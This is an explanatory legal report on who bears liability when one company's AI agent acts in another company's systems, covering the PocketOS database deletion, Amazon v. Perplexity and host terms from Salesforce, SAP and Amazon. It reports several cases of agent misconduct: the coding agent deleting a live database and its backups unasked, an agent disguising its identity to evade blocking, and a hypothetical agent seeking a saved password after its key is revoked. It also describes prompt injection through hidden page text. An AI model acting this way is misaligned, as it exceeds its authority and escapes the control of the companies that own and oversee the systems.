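# Liability and agreements when one company's AI agent acts inside another company's systems

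## The companies involved, the ways an agent gets in, and the legal terms

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal someone gave it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a repeating cycle in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Companies use agents to order stock, write code and answer customers. Some of that work takes the agent into another company's system, where it can buy, change or delete things. Most of the law on who pays for a loss the agent causes there was made before AI agents existed.

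A pump manufacturer might use an agent that orders bearings through a supplier's ordering system when stock runs low. If a sales file loads twice, forecast demand doubles, and the agent orders 40,000 bearings when the company needs only 20,000. No employee reviews the order, and the supplier has packed the goods by the time a buyer notices. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide, *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, describes almost exactly this failure, with write-downs and disputes over cancellation as the likely results. The Institute for Supply Management's *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives less dramatic examples, such as an agent that goes over budget or buys during a price spike.

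### The parties

The manufacturer is the deploying company because it set the agent to work for its own purposes. The supplier is the host because it owns the system in which the agent acts. The manufacturer may well have bought the agent from an agent provider, which may rent the AI model inside it from a model developer. Sometimes there is also a user, a person other than the deploying company whose account the agent uses or whose instructions it follows, such as a shopper who lets an agent into a personal store account.

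An incident in April 2026 illustrates most of these roles. PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent wiped the company's live database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. So PocketOS was the deploying company, Cursor the agent provider, Anthropic the model developer and Railway the host. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee.

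One firm can fill several roles. Railway is both host and agent provider because it offers customers its own agent. Amazon is the host in its lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent, but it also supplies an agent through its "Buy For Me" feature, which sends customers' payment and delivery details to outside merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. A manufacturer that builds its own purchasing agent is its own agent provider, so it has one fewer company to share a loss with. It is therefore safer to identify a firm's role by what it did in the particular transaction than by what kind of firm it is.

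### Three routes in

The simplest route is an API (application programming interface), the channel a host offers for other software to read or change things in its system. The supplier issues the manufacturer a credential, such as a secret key or token, and the agent attaches it to each request. The request comes from the machine the agent runs on, which may be the manufacturer's server, or the agent provider's if the manufacturer bought the agent as an online service. The supplier sees the key and the command but not the instruction that led to the command. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled the deletion request as it would have handled one from a routine script, because the token was valid.

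On this route, the host can stop an agent by cancelling the key, the deploying company by withdrawing it, and the agent provider by shutting down a service it runs. The host can also set technical limits in advance to reduce the damage an agent can do. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that such limits arguably restrain software more strongly than the law restrains human agents. That depends on somebody setting them well. Railway offered tokens confined to a single project, but the one the agent found on the PocketOS machine gave access to the whole account, and the API at the time deleted data immediately with no undo. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay.

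An agent that takes the browser route works through a person's logged-in account, reading pages and clicking buttons. If the browser runs on the user's own computer, that computer sends the requests, and the agent looks very like an ordinary customer to the host. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser identified itself as Google Chrome, according to Mogin Law's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Other agents run their browser on the provider's servers, which then send the requests. To stop the agent, the user can log out or the provider can switch the feature off. The host can suspend the account or try to recognise and block the software, though it may lock out a paying customer. An employer may not know about the agent at all. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations already have unapproved agents in use.

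The remaining route passes through an intermediary, either a connector or another agent. The best-known standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives AI applications a common way to reach tools and data. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the chain of connections. A user works in an application, which runs one or more MCP clients. These connect to MCP servers, which reach the databases and services behind them, while separate authorization servers handle permission. (MCP documents call the application the "host", but we use that word in a different sense here.) An MCP server can be a local process or a remote service, so the computer that finally contacts the supplier's system may belong to the manufacturer, a connector company or the supplier itself.

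How much the host can see and control depends partly on who runs the connector. Railway runs its own MCP server, where the customer logs in, chooses which projects the agent may touch and gets a short-lived token, so Railway can see and limit what the agent does. If someone else runs the connector and it merely forwards a token it received, the host's logs may show the wrong source and identity, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), forbids such forwarding, but a host cannot assume that every connector complies.

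The manufacturer's agent might hand the ordering job to a logistics company's agent, which then places the order, so the supplier deals only with the last agent in the chain. Reid and colleagues say that an agent that creates other agents should generally pass on only part of its permissions. They also point out that a contract or a platform's terms can govern a link between two organisations, while a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance.

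### The legal terms

A contract consists of promises that a court will enforce between the parties who made them. If the order for 40,000 bearings stands, the manufacturer owes the price. Tort law covers civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract, such as carelessly damaging someone's property. A rental business that lost its bookings in the PocketOS outage has a contract with PocketOS but probably none with Cursor, so a claim against Cursor would have to rest mainly on tort. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing English contract and tort rules will govern most harm from AI.

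Legal agency is the relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent's acts can then bind the principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains the two grounds for this in American law. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces to something the principal did.

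In a 1917 New York case, Thomas A. Edison, Inc. sent an agent to hire singers and privately told him to promise pay only out of each recital's takings. The agent promised ordinary fees, and the company had to honour them because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. By contrast, a federal court in Massachusetts held in 2006 that a Recovery Express e-mail address alone did not give a man apparent authority to act for the company, which had merely let him use its e-mail. He had used the address to order scrap railcars, and his cheque for about $116,000 bounced, but Recovery Express did not have to pay.

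A software agent is not automatically an agent in law. DeMott writes that in American common law, principal and agent must both be persons, which includes companies and governments but not computer programs. A program is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even when it malfunctions in unforeseen ways. An employer can sometimes escape liability for what an employee does on a private errand, but DeMott allows no such escape for a program. American statutes on electronic transactions also treat programs as tools. According to the law firm Freshfields, English law starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), written with Indian law in view, adds that an AI agent can owe no duties, so the loyalty and care a human agent would owe must come from elsewhere, such as the deploying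 company.

In about 2006, DeMott was writing about programs that traded within limits someone had coded. It is less certain whether the instrument view applies neatly to software that chooses its own steps. Blycha and colleagues quote the November 2026 share-offering documents in which Anthropic tells investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the company deploying it. That uncertainty does not give the supplier a claim against the software, which has no money and cannot be sued.

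Unlike the software, an agent provider is a legal person, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that the provider could be its customer's agent in law, with the liability that follows. If the provider went beyond its authority, the customer might still ratify the act by approving it afterwards. A manufacturer that discovers the surplus bearings and starts building pumps with them risks ratifying the provider's act.

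Attribution is the legal rule that treats an act done by software as the act of a particular person or company. For example, an order sent with the manufacturer's key counts as the manufacturer's order. Engineers use the same word for tracing which agent caused an outcome. Even when a technical record shows that an agent had permission to send a request, it may not establish who is legally responsible for that request.

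An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated cause. Suppose an agent provider promises to cover the manufacturer if a host complains that the agent entered without permission, and a host then wins $300,000 from the manufacturer. The provider owes the manufacturer $300,000. A liability cap, which is a contractual limit on what one party can be made to pay the other, can reduce that amount. If the provider's contract caps everything it owes, including the indemnity, at a year's fees of $50,000, the provider pays $50,000 and the manufacturer bears the other $250,000. The host never agreed to the cap, so it can still collect its full award from the manufacturer.

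### Four ways an act goes wrong

Sometimes an agent enters a system without the host's permission, which is a problem even if it does nothing else wrong. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. An agent that slips past such a block lacks permission even if it then pays the right bill. This category also includes far more serious conduct. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company caused or allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems through impersonation and stolen credentials.

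In other cases the agent correctly follows a bad instruction. A manager types a reorder quantity of 5,000 instead of 500, and the agent buys 5,000. The order for 40,000 bearings is harder to classify. The manufacturer's file was wrong, which suggests a bad instruction, but the manufacturer will say that a competent agent should have spotted the duplicate. Deploying companies and their agent providers are likely to spend much of their time arguing about cases like this.

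An agent may also depart from its instructions. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database, though nobody had told it to. Abdelwahab says it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. The agent used a genuine token, which Railway's system accepted, so to Railway, the host, this looked like a customer deleting its own data.

Finally, an outsider may have taken control of the agent or its credentials. With prompt injection, someone plants instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a product description, and the agent follows them. The request then comes from the real agent, on its usual machine and with its usual key, so the network address won't reveal the attack. Someone who steals the key can send requests from anywhere without using the agent, though an unfamiliar network address may reveal the theft. Model Context Protocol warns that attackers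 can take tokens from the client's storage or from a server's logs.

The host's log may look the same in all four cases, with a valid key and a well-formed command. Telling the cases apart usually requires records that the deploying company or the agent provider holds, especially the agent's instructions and its log of the steps it took.

### The order of questions in a dispute

1. Which company filled each role, and by which route did the request arrive? The answer shows whose records to ask for.
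2. Did the law on computer access and the host's own terms let this agent in? An agent can have a customer's consent and still lack the host's.
3. Whose credential did the request carry, and who can prove what instruction lay behind it? This is where a bad instruction, a departure from instructions and an outsider's attack begin to separate.
4. Does the act bind the deploying company? If the order for bearings stands, the supplier can simply claim the price.
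5. If the deploying company says it never authorised the act, who bears the loss? Much may depend on what checks the two sides had agreed and whether they followed them.
6. Did the damage reach anyone outside the contracts, such as the deploying company's own customers?
7. Which indemnities and caps apply? They come last because they move a loss between the parties to a contract, and until the earlier answers are in, nobody knows whose loss it is.

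## Checking whether computer-access law lets the agent in

The pump manufacturer's agent orders bearings with a key that the supplier issued for that purpose, so nobody disputes its right to enter. Computer-access law matters when a host never agreed to the agent or withdrew its agreement. Often the agent enters against the host's wishes through the login of a customer who wants it there.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hacking, and it is still mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. The most important case for AI agents is Amazon's suit against Perplexity. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states including California, held that Perplexity's shopping agent probably did not violate the Act. The ruling depended heavily on where the software ran, so it protects some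 agents much better than others.

### What the host has to prove

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), a summary of the Ninth Circuit's judgment, gives the elements of the civil claim that Amazon brought. The host has to prove that:

1. the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
2. it had no authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation it had;
3. it obtained information as a result;
4. the information came from a "protected computer", which includes any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce; and
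5. one or more people lost at least $5,000 in total within a year.

An agent that loads a page of prices has obtained information, and practically every computer on the internet counts as a "protected computer". Disputes about agents are therefore mostly about whether the agent accessed the computer, whether it was authorised to do so, and whether the loss reached $5,000.

The Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, checking for damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the host reaches $5,000 after 50 hours of tracing and blocking an agent. Lost advertising sales are harder to count, because an agent that ignores the adverts on a shop's pages may reduce the shop's earnings without interrupting its service.

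California has its own statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed, and it defines access more broadly than federal law does. A host that suffers any damage or loss can sue, with no $5,000 minimum, and can recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether the intruder changed or deleted anything. A small supplier that lost only a few hours of staff time might therefore have a case under California law but not under the CFAA.

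A different part of the CFAA applies to anyone who knowingly sends a command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation, whether or not they accessed the computer. The host must show that somebody intended the damage, so this part doesn't cover a company whose agent deleted a database by mistake. The Act also covers reckless and accidental damage, but only after intentional, unauthorised access, so the host must still prove who entered and that they lacked permission.

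### Earlier rulings on permission

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that this did not exceed authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) pairs this case with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data is not access without authorisation. For agents, the CFAA therefore mainly restricts getting past access barriers. If the supplier's key gives access to both the order form and the price list, an agent that reads the price list for a forbidden purpose has probably not violated the CFAA, though it may have put its company in breach of contract.

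*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned who may let a third party past a login barrier. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In 2008 it began using members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to promote itself. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that the members' permission was enough at first but not after the letter. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank, which can eject that person despite the friend's permission.

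In the same judgment, the time Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding was enough to meet the $5,000 threshold. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not violate the CFAA without something more, such as ignoring a direct order to leave.

In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal district court in California reached the opposite result on one product. BrandTotal, an advertising-research company, offered a browser extension that collected data about the adverts its users saw. The court found that the 2021 version took only data that Meta had already sent to the users, and did not itself contact Meta's servers. BrandTotal had therefore not accessed those servers through that extension, so Meta's refusal of permission did not matter.

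### How Amazon's case against Perplexity developed

Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to the judgment, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site, and the browser carries them out, so the requests that reach Amazon come from the user's computer.

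Browsers normally send a short line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software making a request. Perplexity chose not to use it to show when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted this disclosure so that it could block the Assistant without blocking the customer.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity predates Comet and, according to Retail Insight Network, goes back to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says that it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity responded to its objections by releasing new versions that avoided detection. On October 31, 2025, Kaba wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity must stop its agents from covertly entering the store (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity called this bullying. Amazon sued on November 4, and MLex's *Amazon files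 US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes its argument that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. Her reasoning was close to that in *Power Ventures*. Amazon had not authorised the access, and it made no difference that its customers had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

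On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, finding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon's objection outweighed its customers' consent. Following *Van Buren*, the court took access to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which the court read as a person or company, and it called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In the court's view, the user entered Amazon's system with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not enter it by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

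The court said *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter because that judgment was mostly about authorisation, not access. It did not treat *BrandTotal* as a perfect match either, because the Assistant does more than passively collect data. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity enter its systems. Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for much the same reasons as the federal one.

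Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court. Amazon had complained of a worse shopping experience, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant because they had chosen to use it. The judges also found the evidence of security risks limited.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

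The case then resumed in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The allegation is unproven, but it could matter a great deal because the August ruling rests on the facts then before the court about what those servers do.

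Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords. A company can evidently block an agent from its systems without waiting for a court ruling.

### Is the user really the one who enters?

Amazon argued that even if the agent reaches the store through the user's computer, the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). Judge Eric Tung, one of the three appeal judges, suggested something similar at the hearing. Stockopedia reports him saying that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. Perplexity maintained that its agent does nothing different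 from a person visiting the same site in a browser.

Perplexity said that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer adverts than about security, as FindLaw recounts, and Amazon denied it. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and publishers also filed briefs. Publishers have a lot at stake because, if the user always counts as the one who enters, a subscriber's agent can read articles behind a paywall and the publisher has no CFAA claim against the company that supplies the agent, even after telling that company to stop.

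Civil-liberties groups worried about the opposite result. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, which often depend on volunteers who lend access to their accounts. If Amazon were right, a platform could use a warning letter to turn unwelcome research into a potential crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the more technical argument that users operate the Assistant and Perplexity itself does not access Amazon's computers.

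The court was right that software is not a person, but this does little to help Perplexity, because a person can use software to access a computer. Companies count as persons under the CFAA, so Perplexity could in principle have been the one using it. Perplexity's case was helped more by the fact that, on the evidence before the court, its own servers did not contact Amazon's directly.

The ruling makes most sense if it depends both on whose machine sent the requests and on who wanted the visit. Criminals often take over strangers' computers and use them to attack other systems. The requests then come from the stranger's machine on instructions from the criminal's server, which is technically rather like Comet, but nobody would say that the stranger accessed the target. The difference is that a Comet user asked the Assistant to go shopping.

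An agent sometimes accesses a system its user did not want it to access. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the agent open that person's shopping account and copy the order history. Neither the user nor the agent provider intended this access, so the outsider who planted the text, and who did intend it, may be the only one who meets the CFAA's requirement of intent.

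The court's reasoning is weakest on the California claim. Perplexity's servers work out how the Assistant should move through the store, which sounds like causing access even if it is not access. The court replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses or causes the access, and that this was the user, but more than one party can cause the same access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but observes that the court treated the two statutes almost identically although California's is broader. A California state court could reasonably read the state's statute differently.

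Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's post, adds two comparisons. In a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that offered remote video recording, the court held that customers, rather than Cablevision, made the recordings because they pressed the button. But Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, which are unclear, RMG also passed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses. Perhaps a provider becomes responsible once it does enough to help. Goldman objects that nobody knows how much is enough, so courts will reach inconsistent results and companies will spend heavily on their defense.

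### Agents on a company's own servers

When an agent's browser runs on the agent provider's servers instead, those servers contact the host directly, and the provider can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. This arrangement looks more like Power's, so a provider that continues after receiving a letter from the host is taking a serious risk.

The provider would still have a defence, because the user chose the visit and the agent is not a person, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. Cablevision's recorders were also on the company's premises, yet the customers did the copying. That was a copyright case, however, while *Power Ventures* applied the CFAA and still binds courts in the Ninth Circuit. The law firm Shumaker concludes that the system's design, not the label "agentic AI", could decide later cases. The ruling therefore gives providers a legal reason to avoid contacting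 hosts from their own servers, even when that design might be safer or easier to supervise.

Amazon says that Perplexity managed the accounts used for "Buy with Pro" and placed the orders through them. If that is right, this case is simpler, because Perplexity could hardly argue that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's systems.

The pump manufacturer cannot argue that a customer is accessing the supplier's system either, because its agent runs on its own server and buys for its own business. The court's reasoning works against the manufacturer, because if the agent is a tool, the company using it is the one accessing the system. The manufacturer must therefore rely on authorisation, which it has while the supplier's key is valid and loses if the supplier cancels the key and says that the agent must stay out.

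After that point, an agent trying to finish a task may find that its key no longer works and look for another way in, such as a buyer's saved password for the supplier's website. The manufacturer could say that it never intended this, and it is unclear how a court would apply a test of intent to software that chose its own route. But a company that had read the supplier's letter and left the agent running with access to the password would not be in a strong position.

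If an agent provider runs the manufacturer's agent on its servers, the manufacturer gives the instructions and those servers send the requests. The host could plausibly sue either company, and both should act as though the host's letter applies to them.

Computer-access law helps little when an agent had permission to enter and then made a harmful mistake. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token for PocketOS's own account, and Railway had not told it to stay out. A host in Railway's position would struggle to show unauthorised access. Most of the expensive mistakes agents make will probably be of this kind, and the parties will have to resolve disputes over them under other rules.

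### Claims that survive the ruling

The Ninth Circuit decided only what access means under the two statutes, based on the evidence at an early stage of the case. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

The most likely tort is trespass to chattels, which means intentionally interfering with someone's movable property, in this case a server. In 2000 a federal court in California stopped Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions, from sending about 100,000 automated requests a day to eBay. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had e-mailed criticism of Intel to thousands of its staff, because the e-mails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A shopping agent that loads a few dozen pages puts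 about as much strain on a server as a human shopper does, so a host would have difficulty winning this claim unless it could show that many agents together caused heavy traffic.

Contract is more promising for hosts. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms bind the customers who accepted them, but they may not bind an agent provider.

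The ruling may also have made things worse for users, because they need the host's permission if they are the ones accessing its computers. An ordinary customer with a valid account is probably safe under the CFAA, since *Power Ventures* requires more than a breach of terms, and the Ninth Circuit doubted that Congress meant to expose such people to prosecution. Users are less safe if they get around a block after the host has personally told them to stop. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, and the judgment does not rule it out.

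This matters to businesses because the user may be one of their own employees. If a buyer at the pump manufacturer uses Comet on a supplier's website, Perplexity's victory does not protect the manufacturer, and it makes the buyer, and probably the manufacturer too, the obvious target for the supplier's complaint.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 might apply more easily to a provider like Perplexity. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data on any computer, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. That first computer can be the user's own laptop. A provider whose servers direct the laptop to open a host's page has arguably done what the Act describes, even if its servers never contact the host.

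The provider would then have to show consent from someone entitled to control that kind of access. A shopper may look at their own orders, but it is doubtful that they can also let in a software company against the shop's wishes. The Act also covers people who knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer and are reckless about impairing it, which could matter if an agent deletes data. The Act is a criminal statute and gives the host no separate right to sue, so a British host seeking compensation would normally rely on contract or tort.

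The EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems is narrower. It requires member states to make entering a system intentionally and without right a crime only where the intruder infringes a security measure, and states may leave out minor cases. The preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. The directive therefore gives little help to a host that only forbids agents in its terms, and more to one whose technical block an agent has defeated. Companies can be liable too, including where poor supervision by a senior person made the offence possible. National laws can go further, so a host has to check the law of the country concerned.

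### A test for your own set-up

Under American law, begin with the machine that contacts the host and the account it uses.

| Where the agent runs and how it logs in | Who probably "accesses" the host | What to do if the host objects |
|---|---|---|
| User's computer, user's login | The user | The provider has a good CFAA defence in the Ninth Circuit, but both should check the host's terms |
| Provider's servers, user's login | Unsettled, but the provider should assume that it does | The provider should stop |
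| Provider's servers, account the provider controls | The provider | The provider should stop |
| Deploying company's servers, key from the host | The deploying company | The deploying company should stop, including through any other login |

The network address in the host's logs will often show which row applies, but a deploying company should also ask its agent provider in writing, because a software update can move an agent from one row to another. A host that wants an agent out should write to the company listed in the middle column, cancel any key it issued, and record from the first day the staff hours it spends on the problem. A deploying company needs to make sure such a letter quickly reaches someone who can switch the agent off, and that the agent cannot find another password for the same system.

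## Reading the host's terms for agents

The pump manufacturer's agent has a valid key to the supplier's ordering system, so computer-access law does not bar it. But suppose the supplier runs that system on software from SAP, the German business-software company. SAP restricts which AI agents may call its software, and the supplier may have agreed to those restrictions as SAP's customer. The agent could have the supplier's full permission and still put the supplier in breach of its contract with SAP. Anyone arranging access should therefore ask whose software the host's system runs on and read that company's terms too.

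Three sets of terms from 2026 take quite different approaches. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, issued its *Agent Integration Protocols* (2026) on June 30. They are part of its longer *APIs License and Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on July 20. SAP published version 4.2026a of its *API Policy* (2026) in late April, and that version still appears to be current. Amazon added agent rules to its contract with sellers on March 4 (*Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, 2026).

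| | Salesforce | SAP | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone whose AI uses Salesforce's APIs | Customers and partners that use SAP's APIs | Sellers, including for software they buy in |
| What an agent must do | Show its identity, take only the data it needs | Use a route that SAP endorses | Identify itself as automated, follow the Agent Policy, stop on request |
| What the host forbids | Masking an agent's identity, evading rate limits, unauthorised security testing | AI that plans or carries out series of API calls by any other route | Continuing after Amazon says stop |

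### Details that change the meaning

Salesforce allows chains of agents but bans using them to hide which agent started the job. The manufacturer's agent may hand work to a logistics company's agent as long as Salesforce can still see where the request came from. Salesforce uses "must" for some rules and "should" for others. Agents "should" have their own credentials and "should" use channels that Salesforce built for agents where these exist. Treating these two as optional is risky, because the longer terms forbid a developer to share access without Salesforce's written consent.

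The protocols and SAP's policy cover only APIs. Neither applies to an agent that clicks through a logged-in web page, though other terms may restrict it. For example, the American version of SAP's *General Terms and Conditions for Cloud Services* (2023) defines an authorised user as an individual, so an agent using an employee's login may not count as a user.

SAP's ban applies to generative or "(semi-) autonomous" AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls". This broad wording probably covers an agent even if an employee approves each order, and it may well cover a chatbot that picks two look-ups to answer a question about stock. This part of the policy doesn't apply to a fixed script that copies orders every night, because the script is not an AI system.

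The exception for endorsed routes matters more than the ban, and SAP can widen or narrow it without changing the policy, because it describes those routes elsewhere. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the Americas' SAP Users' Group, reports that SAP has since begun to allow MCP servers run by other companies, at the customer's "own risk". SAP's guidance on this route requires customers to authenticate every connection, respect rate limits and follow the API Policy in full, especially its general controls, which include the ban on agents. Read literally, the guidance allows the customer to use this route only if SAP endorses it, and leaves unclear whether SAP does.

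SAP probably regards the route as endorsed, since its webinar slides list it among the company's reference architectures. A customer with much at stake should still get SAP to confirm this in writing. SAP warns developers that even its own MCP adapter is not an endorsed way to give agents access to the APIs of SAP's applications.

Amazon's rules cover "automated software" as well as AI. On Amazon's forum, one seller asked whether this included a program that fetches new orders and returns tracking numbers, and another asked about an outside reimbursement service. A third replied that the link to the Agent Policy led to the wrong page. Sellers would be wise to assume the rules cover both kinds of software. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* also points out a separate ban on using Amazon's materials to train AI models, though its title is more alarming than the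 rules justify.

The seller rules would not have applied to shoppers who used Perplexity's Comet. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) interprets the rules as extending Amazon's position in its dispute with Perplexity to its contracts with sellers.

### What the host can do after a breach

Salesforce can cut off most developers at any time, with or without cause. Members of its partner programme who comply with its rules get 30 days' notice of a cut-off without cause, and Salesforce cannot cut off those who also have a distribution agreement without cause. Salesforce can also audit a developer's systems and records. In separate wording for customers, Salesforce (2026) reserves the right to end an outside company's access without compensating the customer who relied on it. A manufacturer that depends on an agent provider's product should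 therefore ask what kind of Salesforce partner the provider is.

Under the policy, SAP may slow, suspend or end access, and it says only that its actions will be reasonable. A customer's main contract may limit SAP more tightly. Under a French version of its general terms, SAP may suspend the service if continued use is likely to cause material harm to the service or its users. It promises to give prompt notice and to keep the suspension reasonable in scope and length. A customer with that clause could argue that a policy posted online cannot give SAP wider powers.

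Amazon also has an advantage because it holds the seller's money. Under the February 2025 version of the seller agreement, Amazon may suspend an account if the seller fails to cure a serious breach within seven days of notice, or immediately if the seller's conduct has harmed or might harm customers, other sellers or Amazon's legitimate interests. It may also withhold payments while it sees a risk of further violations. A seller whose pricing agent ignores a request to stop could have its sales proceeds frozen long before a court considers whether the agent did any damage.

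### Who pays for a loss

The rule on who pays if an agent causes a loss is in the longer underlying contracts, not in any of the three agent texts.

Salesforce's terms place almost all liability on the developer. The developer is "fully liable" to Salesforce, without a cap, for any damages arising from its use of the APIs, even if it broke no rule. Salesforce accepts no liability to the developer, or at most $1,000 where the law does not allow a complete exclusion. The developer must also indemnify Salesforce against third parties' claims about the developer's application, data, or unlawful or forbidden use of the APIs.

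If an agent provider's software corrupts a customer's sales records and the customer sues Salesforce and wins $200,000, the provider has to defend the case and pay the $200,000, unless the claim arose from Salesforce's own breach. If a fault in Salesforce's API costs the provider $200,000 instead, the provider can expect to recover between nothing and $1,000. California law governs these terms, even for a German developer whose disputes go to the courts in Munich. It does not let a company limit its liability for deliberately injuring someone, but few agent disputes will involve deliberate injury.

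If a partner's separate agreement with Salesforce conflicts with these terms on liability, the separate agreement takes precedence. A customer that builds an agent for its own use is subject to its main services agreement instead. If the pump manufacturer writes an agent for its own Salesforce account, it needs to check the cap in that agreement. If it buys the same agent from a provider that sells it to many companies, the provider is a developer and the harsh terms above apply to the provider.

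SAP's customers have to check their own contracts. In a sample American contract, SAP's *Master Cloud Customer Agreement* (2025), a customer would look for liability clauses in the general terms and conditions. These come last in the order of precedence and the order form comes first, so a cap that the customer negotiated into the order form would prevail. SAP's guidance puts operational responsibility for an outside MCP server "entirely" on the customer or partner. SAP could use this to argue that a failure was the customer's fault, though it isn't a promise to compensate SAP.

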